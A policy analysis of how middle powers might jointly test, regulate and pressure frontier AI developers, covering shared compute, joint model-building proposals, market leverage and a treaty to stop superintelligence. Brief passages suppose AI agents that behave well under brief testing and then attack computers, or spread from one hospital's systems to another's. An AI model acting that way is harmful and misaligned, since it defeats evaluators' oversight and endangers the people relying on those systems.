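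Shipping may be the closest match for a coalition of middle powers. Shipowners can register a vessel in a country with weak supervision, and for a long time other states could do little about it. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports and share the results. Canada joined later. The authorities target ships with poor records, as well as ships registered in countries with poor records, and can hold a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. They did not need permission from countries of registry such as Panama or Liberia, because they inspected the ships in their own ports. Losses of large ships have fallen steeply since the 1990s, though better vessels and navigation explain part of the decline.

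The FATF has influence without a treaty. It publishes a "grey list" of states with weak controls and a "black list" of the worst, and banks treat customers from those states more cautiously. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. That gives governments a strong reason to pass the required laws, but a 2022 FATF review found that countries were much better at passing them than at making them work. The FATF has also been gentler with its strongest members. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but it never put the country on the grey list. An AI organisation would be similarly tempted to go easy on the state whose supervision matters most.

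### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but American law allowed it to delegate much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful than the version described in the original safety assessment, and key FAA officials did not know about the change.

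Certifying jurisdictions would not have caught this, because the United States had one of the world's most respected aviation regulators. An international body can confirm that a regulator has the right laws and enough engineers without noticing that it has left a critical check to the manufacturer. AI regulators would be at least as tempted to delegate such checks, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

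Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's certificate but kept the power to act for themselves. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the EU the day after that, both before the United States. European regulators then examined the aircraft themselves and let it fly again about two months after the Americans did. Members of an AI scheme should similarly accept each other's certificates in normal times, but keep enough expertise to test a model themselves and enough legal authority to suspend it.

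### What states outside the EU could use now

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can adopt the AI Act through their agreement with the EU, as they do with medicines rules. Other governments cannot join the AI Office, but they could write the Code of Practice into their own laws. For instance, they could require developers that have signed the code to send them the same safety documents and incident reports that the AI Office receives. This would add little work for developers, who would already have prepared the documents. The AI Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement, so Canada or Japan could seek such an agreement.

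Without such steps, it is unclear how much the EU's rules protect outsiders. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute in which one side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for Europe. The other side replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making different versions for different markets would be expensive. Both can be right, because if a developer makes its model harder to misuse to meet the EU's rules, Kenyans will probably benefit too, but Kenya's government will not receive the risk assessment unless a legal right or an agreement gives it access.

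States that want to start with a narrower ban could look at the EU's, which since 2 December 2026 has forbidden companies to sell or use AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission also sent questions to Apple's and Google's app stores under a separate law. A small state could likewise regulate the app stores and cloud companies that deliver a product, so it would not have to find every developer.

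The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is also open to countries outside Europe, and eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, five of them from Latin America and none from Africa. The treaty provides a legal framework and regular meetings, but no testers and no power to keep a model off the market.

The most practical option is probably an AI version of the Access Consortium. Four of the consortium's five members, all but Switzerland, already belong to the Network and have worked together on tests. They could ask a developer for one submission, then have Britain test the model's hacking skills while Singapore tests agents in several languages. They would review each other's results before each government decides what to do. This would require a confidentiality agreement and the developer's cooperation,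 but no new treaty or international organisation.

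## Could smaller states pool enough compute to matter?

An AI version of the Access Consortium would need specialists and a fairly small number of computers, because testing a frontier model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. But some advocates of middle-power cooperation want a group of states to train its own frontier model, which would take far more computing power.

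### Training a model and testing one

The largest training run with a published compute estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That would take nearly 350 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers have probably used far more compute than Grok 4 did without publishing figures. Belfield thinks a run of 10^29 operations is possible by 2030.

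The final training run is also a small part of what a model costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. A coalition that budgeted only for the final run could therefore underestimate its research compute bill by a factor of four to ten.

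Tests are much cheaper than training. A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of real AI research tasks for agents, can cost over $300 in model fees and about $360 in chip time. Running a frontier model once through a software-engineering benchmark costs a few hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 hours of GPU time to train a model. Each agent's limit was roughly 1/350,000 of what Grok 4's training took. Extra compute didn't reliably help the agents. One used only 19 hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000.

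A serious safety evaluation costs more than one pass through a benchmark, because testers have to vary the prompts, tools and languages and repeat the tests. If an institute made 1,000 passes at $500 each, it would spend $500,000 before specialists' wages, about a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4. *EarlyEval* describes saving money by stopping an agent once software can predict whether it will succeed. That may suit coding tasks, but a safety tester who stopped early could miss an agent that behaves well for three hours and then attacks another computer.

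Testers need their own chips if they hold the model's weights themselves, but not if the developer runs the model for them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of at least 13 H100s, so in practice testers would use two standard eight-chip servers. A shared cluster of 1,000 H100s could run about 60 copies. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the cluster would cost $13 million to $26 million a year, or at most $2.6 million for each of the Network's ten members. Inspectors could also use it to repeat a small part of a training run.

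### Does an evaluator need its own model?

The UK's AI Security Institute and METR have both examined leading developers' systems without having trained a frontier model themselves. They have been limited mainly by access, staff time and what developers let them publish. The Australian government could not have learned what OpenAI's agent was doing inside the Medicare portal just by owning a model.

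Evaluators depend on AI models to grade answers and read transcripts, and they could lose a commercial model at short notice, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Running an open-weight model on their own machines is a much cheaper safeguard than training their own. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 trailed closed models by six to seven months in cyber skills. An open-weight model might miss some clever attacks, but human graders have to check the results of newer models too.

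A better argument for building models is that people who have trained large ones know where training goes wrong and which shortcuts developers take. An institute can hire some of these people, and it can train small models with deliberate flaws to see whether its tests find them. Neither requires a frontier-scale computer. A joint frontier model therefore needs a justification other than testing, and its advocates mostly cite national independence.

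### The Oxford Martin Blueprint

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues set out the fullest plan in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the Oxford Martin School published on 24 November 2025. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio. They argue that a country relying on American or Chinese AI risks losing access or having its data copied, while a country that avoids those systems could fall behind economically and militarily.

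The case for pooling is that smaller states could share the cost of training a model and then each pay to run it for their own users. Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies.

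Abecassis and colleagues call the potential members "AI bridge powers", meaning countries that have substantial AI talent, data and compute but are too small to sustain frontier development alone. They do not list these countries, but their chart of computing power shows the G7 without the United States, and nearly all the machines they name are in the EU.

They count Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 GPUs; France's Alice Recoque, due in 2026; and five EU "gigafactories", each planned to have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. They give no total, but Jupiter and the gigafactories alone would have at least 524,000 chips. They think existing and planned capacity is probably enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

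**Cost.** Their projections, which extend past trends, are for one leading training run and one leading cluster:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The training figures leave out staff costs, and there is no budget for the whole project. If final training runs took the same share of research compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, a project with a $6.6 billion run in 2028 would spend about $29 billion to $69 billion on research compute.

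Abecassis and colleagues set no dates for founding the partnership or releasing a model, but they urge states to act soon, while a coalition can still afford to train at the frontier.

The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members. States could contribute money, machines, data or staff, and might receive licence rights in proportion to their contributions. Governments would oversee appointed leaders who could make decisions quickly. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

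Safety is the least detailed part of the plan. Abecassis and colleagues want a commitment to responsible development, partly because it would attract researchers, but they do not specify any tests before release, outside audits or level of danger at which work would stop. Members would have to settle those rules before deciding whether to publish a model, because they could not recall the copies afterwards.

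The plan is also optimistic about recruitment. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes a French researcher at a laboratory in California. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* puts nearly 70% of top-tier AI researchers under the two superpowers' control. Both figures could be right, but the second better indicates how many people a coalition would have to lure away.

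### Against the leading projects of late 2026

Abecassis and colleagues put the combined compute of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. These numbers come from a list of known GPU clusters that omits most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents that December, more than the list shows for the whole United States.

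The European machines are also behind schedule. The EU opened its tender for up to seven gigafactories in July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028.

In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, roughly estimates that competing at the frontier would cost $500 billion over four years. This includes about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips, 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, about $65 billion for staff, and $25 billion to buy companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Leicht acknowledges that his figures could be off by a lot. His estimate is much higher than the Blueprint's because he prices an entire developer, including its experiments and internal AI agents.

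| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Known clusters in the G7 without the United States | 79,000 | October 2025; Abecassis and colleagues |
| Seven EU gigafactories | About 1.75 million | Mid-2028 or later; assumes 100,000 chips at each, every chip equal to 2.5 H100s |
| Leicht's project | About 7.5 million | End of a four-year build; same assumption about chips |
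| All the compute OpenAI used | 1.7 million | December 2025; Epoch AI's estimate |
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | July 2026; Epoch AI's projection |
| Meta's Hyperion | 3.7 million | January 2028; Epoch AI's projection |

Colossus 2 and Hyperion are each a single site. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest data center, and estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia using Chinese chips had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Some middle powers will also host large data centers, but often for American customers. Epoch AI expects a site in the United Arab Emirates to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, with OpenAI as its user.

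Suppose the EU finished all seven gigafactories, linked them together and gave them to one training run for 96 days:

1.75 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.3 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10^27 operations

That is almost 12 times the compute used to train Grok 4. But if training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest in mid-2028 will need about 6 × 10^28 operations. If they grow more slowly from Grok 4's level, reaching Belfield's figure of 10^29 in 2030, it will need about 1.2 × 10^28. The gigafactories could therefore supply between a tenth and a half of the compute for a frontier run. Newer chips would raise that share, but private investors are unlikely to turn away every other customer for three months.

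### CERN and Airbus

Advocates of joint development usually cite one of two European precedents. One is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve states founded in 1954. At the time, European physicists were leaving for the United States, and no European country could easily afford accelerators on the American scale. CERN's members contribute in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Their contributions now total well over a billion Swiss francs a year. The council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994. The collider cost four to five billion francs to build and started up in 2008, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012. The United States had tried to build a larger collider mostly by itself, but Congress cancelled the project in 1993 after spending about $2 billion.

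CERN's members had a clear reason to share one machine and little to fight over. Its convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results available, and nobody expected the machine to produce anything they could sell at a profit. The members could tolerate a 14-year wait for the collider because the delay would not make the Higgs boson any harder to find.

An AI project could share equipment in the same way, but publishing all its results would help competitors and criminals. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European project to strengthen the economy and security. Those aims would give members many reasons to disagree about how to share secrets and profits.

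Airbus is closer to that purpose. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to develop a wide-body airliner, the A300, because none of them could challenge the American manufacturers alone. The British government pulled out in 1969, but Britain's Hawker Siddeley stayed to make the wings. French and German companies set up Airbus in 1970. The A300 entered service in 1974 and sold so badly that Airbus once went more than a year without an order. In 1977 Airbus lent four aircraft to the American airline Eastern, which then bought 23. In 2003 Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time.

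Governments kept Airbus going through those 36 years with loans that it repaid as aircraft sold. The United States put the subsidised financing at $18 billion, and the World Trade Organization authorised American tariffs in response, though it also ruled against American support for Boeing. Brookings attributes Airbus's success to a single company with its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery, and customers that placed binding orders. It contrasts this with Gaia-X, a European cloud computing initiative that spent years on standards and pilot projects but had little capital and no product that any single party was responsible for.

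The A300 stayed in production for more than 30 years, so a late start did not ruin it, but an AI model can lose its customers within months. Airbus also bought American engines for the A300, much as an AI coalition would buy Nvidia's chips, but the United States now treats advanced chips as a matter of national security and could block the sale.

Taipei Times (2025) published a call for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would train open models and give them away. Airbus could repay its loans because it sold aircraft, but this laboratory would need permanent subsidies or some other income. Companies have begun to combine on a much smaller scale. Cohere did so with the German developer Aleph Alpha, and *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) connects the deal to middle powers' search for alternatives to American and Chinese AI.

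### Should a coalition build one anyway?

Building a joint model would add a competitor to a race that many of its likely members say they want to control. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a responsible project would compete for researchers who care about safety, and so push other developers to behave better. But they also want it to "track or even surpass the AI frontier", and a project that is behind schedule has a strong incentive to cut its tests short. Its members would also be judging a model they had paid for. Leicht proposes appointing officials to pass messages between the project and its governments. These officials would tell the project when it reached a government's firm limits, but would also warn governments that came too close to slowing it down.

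The coalition might also arrive too late. Leicht expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost, according to Reed's summary of a podcast interview with him. A commenter on the blog Silicon Continent, who claims to have co-written a "CERN for AI" proposal, no longer favours a publicly funded attempt to compete at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues answer that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the leaders while spending less. Leicht finds such comparisons misleading because the low figures often cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu's data support him on that point but don't rule out that followers can save money by copying what works.

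Leicht's project could also weaken safety testing, more by competing for staff than by competing for money. The project would spend about $340 million a day. Even at $10 million a year for each of five developers, the most thorough kind of audit would cost $50 million a year, so one day of the project's budget would pay for almost seven years of audits. Governments could afford both, and cancelling the project would not necessarily free its money for auditors. But Leicht wants about 3,000 technical employees and would pay 150 senior researchers $5 million to $8 million a year each. Safety institutes need some of the same people and could not match those salaries.

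Supporters also claim that states building their own model would gain expertise and bargaining power. Abecassis and colleagues are right that even a failed project would leave behind trained people and useful data. But bargaining power depends on how good the model is. If it were two years behind the frontier, other governments could download something better, and threatening to use it would worry nobody. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj proposes that allies first pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and use it to bargain for access.

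The most persuasive reason for smaller states to build a frontier model is to insure against losing access altogether. Leicht prefers deals with the United States, and Schwab and colleagues cite his earlier view that the urge for AI sovereignty is a "miscalibrated reflex". But in *The Moonshot*, written after the June order on Anthropic's models, he argues that a country needs its own frontier model if such models confer a decisive advantage and the United States can't be relied on to supply them. A government that accepts both assumptions might reasonably pay to build one, but it would still need some way to check other countries' models.

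### What ECFR and Brookings propose instead

ECFR proposes that the EU start a club of middle powers to look for cheaper routes to advanced AI. Members would fund joint research on less established approaches, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world. France and Germany took a first step in November 2025 with a Frontier AI Initiative backed by 30 leading researchers. The EU would also open its gigafactories to other members in return for money and access to their computers, including those in Britain and Canada. ECFR accepts that a successful new method would probably still need a lot of compute to reach its potential. The research could fail, but members would lose much less than Leicht's $500 billion, and the shared computers would have other uses.

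Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries share what needs scale and keep control of how they use it. They would focus on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about who controls a product than about its price. The first joint project could build on Noetra, a Japanese initiative with 44 investors that is developing models for robots. Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and its roadmap runs to around 2030. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and major spending would need a supermajority, so no single state could block it.

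Brookings estimates that its plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national schemes could supply tens of billions. It proposes closing part of the gap through public purchasing, on which EU authorities already spend about €2 trillion a year. If governments committed some of that to joint products, companies could borrow against the orders, as Airbus did. Brookings would also let members adapt American or Chinese open-weight models where that was safe and cheap, so they wouldn't have to train everything themselves.

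Neither plan would give its members a right to inspect OpenAI or Google. ECFR would leave governance until later, but Brookings includes testing in what members could share. The machines in both plans would be large enough to run tests. If the owners of one gigafactory set aside 1% of its 100,000 chips, the Network's institutes would have 1,000 to share.

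## What leverage would a coalition have over those outside it?

Smaller states that want OpenAI or Google to hand over an unreleased model need leverage, which means they must be able to withhold something the developer or its government wants. They have more leverage than their share of the world's compute suggests. Frontier developers sell to these states' citizens and ministries, use chips that nobody could make without these states' machines, and hire many of these states' researchers. But a government that withheld any of these would also harm itself, so its threat would work only if others believed it would accept that harm.

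### What members could withhold

| Source of leverage | Who controls it | How fast it acts | Cost to the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Members' legislatures and regulators | Weeks under an existing law; years if members need a new one | Businesses and the public lose a model or get it late |
| Public procurement | Ministries and agencies that buy AI services | At the next contract or renewal | Public services may have to use a weaker or dearer model |
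| Chip-making equipment, materials and memory | A few companies, under their own governments' export controls and partly under American ones | Months for memory; a year or more for machines | Exporters lose sales, perhaps for good; the United States may withhold finished chips |
| Sites and power for data centres | Host governments and grid operators | Slow for planned sites; faster for existing ones | Investment goes elsewhere |
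| Researchers | Mostly the researchers themselves | Slow, unless many act together | High salaries to attract them home |

Italy gave an early example of a state using access to its market as leverage over an AI firm. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check, and a form for people who did not want OpenAI to train models on their data. The authority could move quickly because it already had a law to enforce. However, these changes demanded little of OpenAI, and Italy might not have won a larger concession so easily. People also got around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then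 recovered, as more people used tools to bypass the restriction.

Procurement is a gentler option. A health ministry can usually require an independent audit in its next contract without a new law, and private companies can still use whatever AI systems they like. A developer that refuses the audit therefore loses only the government's business.

A coalition's strongest leverage would be over the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, but this would also be the most dangerous to use. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Brookings notes that the American industry also buys optics, wafers and measuring equipment from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but it advises against using these supplies to apply pressure because that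 would invite a confrontation. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks governments might resort to it if their next few years go badly enough.

The Dutch government would not be free to decide alone whether to ban exports of lithography machines, since American rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Even under a ban, developers could keep training and selling models on the millions of chips already installed. A shortage of new machines would hurt only when chipmakers wanted to expand.

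If a coalition restricts exports, the countries affected may find other suppliers or build their own industries. In July 2019, during a quarrel over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened exports of three chemicals that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays. Korean factories kept running because their owners found other suppliers and the government paid for domestic production. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost much of their Korean trade. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes a similar reaction in Beijing, where American export controls made officials more determined not to rely on any other power for critical technology. The United States would have the same incentive. Reed, summarising an interview with Leicht, notes that it could rebuild the relevant industries at home and then cut its allies out.

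Host governments could make inspections a condition of planning permission or a grid connection. The Emirates and Bahrain, which both signed the Call for Control, have American data centres on their territory. But many countries want this investment, so a company that disliked the terms for a new site could build it elsewhere. Hosts also take on a physical risk. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain during the war that began in February 2026.

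Governments have the least control over researchers. A democracy cannot order its citizens home from San Francisco and can only make them a better offer. Researchers have sometimes used their own influence over their employers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes a policy advocate who said, at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, that staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". The remark was anonymous and second-hand, and staff who hold that view might not risk their jobs over a foreign government's demand.

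### Common market conditions

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge, a policy analyst, and Robert C. Orr, a former UN official, proposed in a Project Syndicate commentary that middle powers jointly set conditions for access to their markets (summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit a model only if its developer had accepted testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities, jointly fund safety research, and set up common systems for monitoring and reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to have a joint agenda, with red lines for frontier AI, in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

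These countries have large markets, but not all of their governments are willing. Apart from the EU's members, only South Africa among them signed the Call for Control at its launch. Most of them also lack a suitable law. The survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues shows that starting points on risk assessment are uneven.

| Jurisdiction | Legal position on assessing the risks of general-purpose AI, July 2026 |
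|---|---|
| EU | Binding duties on developers of models with systemic risk |
| South Korea | Binding risk-management duties on AI businesses, including developers; no binding duty to have a model evaluated |
| Australia | A binding online safety standard for suppliers of internet services, which does not reach model developers |
| Brazil | Binding rules for courts that use AI and for people who distribute synthetic campaign material; a 2023 bill would reach developers |
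| UK | Many provisions, but they mostly direct public bodies to watch for risks |
| Japan | Guidance only |
| Kenya | Guidance and strategy; a 2026 bill would put duties on developers |
| Chile and Nigeria | Bills only |
| South Africa | Nothing; the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 |

Of the partners LaForge and Orr name, only the EU and South Korea could start from a general law that already binds model developers. Australia plans a bill for 2027. Britain is not on their list, but it has said it will consider legislation on reporting serious incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

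The partners would also have to agree on which models the condition covers. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI. Fifteen rely on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger and let officials designate a model. A developer could therefore be covered in South Korea but reasonably argue that it is exempt in Japan.

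The survey by Schwab and colleagues probably understates what governments could do quickly. It excludes national security law and counts general laws only if their text addresses harms specific to general-purpose AI. Italy stopped ChatGPT with a data protection law that was not written for AI. Other governments may be able to use their consumer safety or critical infrastructure rules in a similar way, though a court might not accept such an improvised use for long.

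### A hypothetical ultimatum

A coalition could set conditions that outside developers must meet to sell in its market. A developer will comply if the profit it would lose in that market exceeds the cost of compliance and delay. The coalition's threat to exclude a developer is credible only if its members can bear losing access to the developer's model.

A developer has worldwide revenue of $50 billion a year. A coalition demands tests and an audit, which cost $0.2 billion. The developer also has to hold back its new model everywhere for 60 days, and each day costs it $30 million, or $1.8 billion in all. It therefore complies if:

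$50 billion × coalition's share of revenue × profit margin > $2 billion

Users in the coalition get benefits worth $2 more than the price for every $1 they spend on the model. If they lose access to the model, they switch to a substitute that provides some of those benefits. Their governments will tolerate a loss of up to $0.60 for every $1 of spending. Better substitutes also reduce the developer's profit margin by forcing it to charge less.

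| | Poor substitute, with 50% of the benefits | Fair substitute, with 75% | Close substitute, with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit margin | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Members' loss per $1 of spending | $1.00, too much to bear | $0.50, bearable | $0.20, bearable |
| Coalition has 5% of revenue | $1.3 billion at stake; developer refuses | $1.0 billion; refuses | $0.6 billion; refuses |
| Coalition has 15% | $3.8 billion; refuses because the threat is not credible | $3.0 billion; complies | $1.9 billion; refuses |
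| Coalition has 30% | $7.5 billion; refuses because the threat is not credible | $6.0 billion; complies | $3.8 billion; complies |

A coalition that cannot do without the model fails even with a larger market. Very good substitutes make the coalition's threat easier to believe, but they also leave the developer with less profit to protect. At 15% of revenue, the coalition succeeds only in the middle column.

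The result changes a great deal if the coalition requires the 60-day wait only in its own market. For a 5% coalition, the delay would then cost the developer $0.09 billion. The tests and audit would bring the total cost of compliance to $0.29 billion, and the developer would accept if the substitute was fair or close. But the model would already be on sale elsewhere during the tests, and people or agents using it abroad could still attack computers in the coalition.

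A coalition's leverage also depends on who supplies the substitute. If a rival developer has accepted the tests, members lose little, and the company that refused may lose those customers permanently. If all the leading developers refuse together, members may have to fall back on open-weight models. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese ones are available at very low cost. A safety condition could then move hospitals from an unaudited American model to an unaudited Chinese one, with little if any gain in safety.

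### Free riding

Suppose five countries make up the 15% coalition with a fair substitute, and each accounts for 3% of the developer's revenue. If one leaves, the other four account for 12%, and the developer still complies because it has $2.4 billion at stake. It delays and tests the model for the whole world, so the country that left gets the same safety without taking part and avoids a quarrel with Washington. Each of the five would like to be the one that leaves. If a second country leaves, the stake falls to $1.8 billion and the developer refuses. Each of the four remaining members therefore has a reason to stay, but an opponent has to win over only one of them to end the scheme.

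The economist Scott Barrett argued that because no authority above states can force them to join an environmental treaty or remain in it, the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining. In a 1994 paper, he found that such agreements could attract many members mainly when they achieved little more than countries would have achieved separately. When the potential gains from cooperation were largest, the stable group was usually small.

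Some treaties have given countries a reason to join, even early. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. The treaty could take effect only once countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of these substances had joined, which reduced the risk of joining first.

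William Nordhaus proposed a similar idea in 2015, the "climate club", whose members would keep to a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. In his model, no large club survived without a penalty. A tariff of a few per cent kept most regions in the club when the carbon price was modest, but it worked less well as the price rose. The tariff generally benefited the countries that charged it, so they had an incentive to carry out the threat. Members of a coalition that shuts out the best AI model would have an incentive not to, because they would lose by excluding it.

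An AI club could instead try to reward membership by giving only members its full test reports, time on its shared computers, and the lower prices that come from buying together. These benefits would help keep a small country in the club, but they would matter less to Japan or Germany. Reserving incident warnings for members would be unwise, because an AI agent that got into a non-member's hospital could use the hospital's computers to attack those of a member.

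### Retaliation and separate deals

The United States can respond quickly when another country taxes its technology companies. On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies.

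Brookings expects similar pressure if middle powers try to organise their own AI capacity, even if they present the effort as cooperation. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose semiconductor tariffs on national security grounds, or remind allies that it defends them. A demand for access to unreleased models would presumably provoke a stronger response.

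In the hypothetical case, a little retaliation might be enough to push losses to the limit of what the coalition could tolerate. The 15% coalition with a fair substitute would lose $3.75 billion a year without the model and could tolerate losing $4.5 billion, which leaves a margin of $0.75 billion. A 1% tariff on $75 billion of exports would use up that margin if the exporters absorbed all of it. Canada alone normally sells the United States several times $75 billion of goods in a year.

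Members could prepare by agreeing to share such losses. Since December 2023 the EU has had a law that lets it respond collectively when a foreign government puts economic pressure on one member, but a coalition that included Canada, Japan and Kenya would have to create its own arrangement. Brookings also recommends practical protections, such as stockpiling chips and using software that customers can move between cloud providers.

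A quieter way to break a coalition is to offer one member something the others can't have. The Biden administration wrote a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips, though the Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025 before it took effect. A small group of close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, while a large middle group would have faced limits on the shipments needed for the biggest projects (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule split the EU, putting Germany in the first group and Poland in the second. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a similar tendency with models in 2026, as American officials consider giving only selected trusted partners access to frontier models.

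The United States has also begun to treat membership of rival groups as a test of loyalty. Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that warned governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The letter was probably aimed at a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But its wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers, and Kazakhstan signed the Call for Control in September. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

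A government might reasonably prefer a separate deal with the United States. BetaKit reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed in June that the United States could lead an AI coalition. One adviser at the Ottawa meeting thought nothing would happen if Carney alone called for a pause in AI development. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a bargain in which middle powers keep supplying chips and the United States keeps supplying frontier AI. It worries that the United States could abandon the bargain once it no longer needed their help. As a remedy, it discusses a "kill switch" that would let allies destroy American data centres if they lost access to frontier AI, but no American government seems likely to accept this.

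ECFR observes that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain, a close ally. Bremmer (2026) fears that if middle powers do not act together, Washington and Beijing will lock in bilateral deals on digital systems and infrastructure across the developing world, making it much harder for others to check their power.

### A plan to prevent superintelligence

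LaForge and Orr want tests and audits, but the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI want to go much further and stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans. They argue that middle powers can't win a race to build it and can't count on the winner to respect their independence, even if people keep control of the technology. They have therefore designed an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower.

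The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so that the first to sign would not face retaliation alone. The EU and India together could reach both thresholds, with roughly 21% of GDP at market exchange rates and 23% of the population. The population threshold would be much harder to reach without India, because the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together have less than a tenth of the world's people.

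Members would then apply pressure in steps:

1. From the start, they would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
2. If a non-member pursued dangerous research outside an agreed verification system, members would strengthen the export controls and then add targeted sanctions.
3. If it went further, they would impose broad embargoes and finally isolate its whole economy.
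4. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defence.

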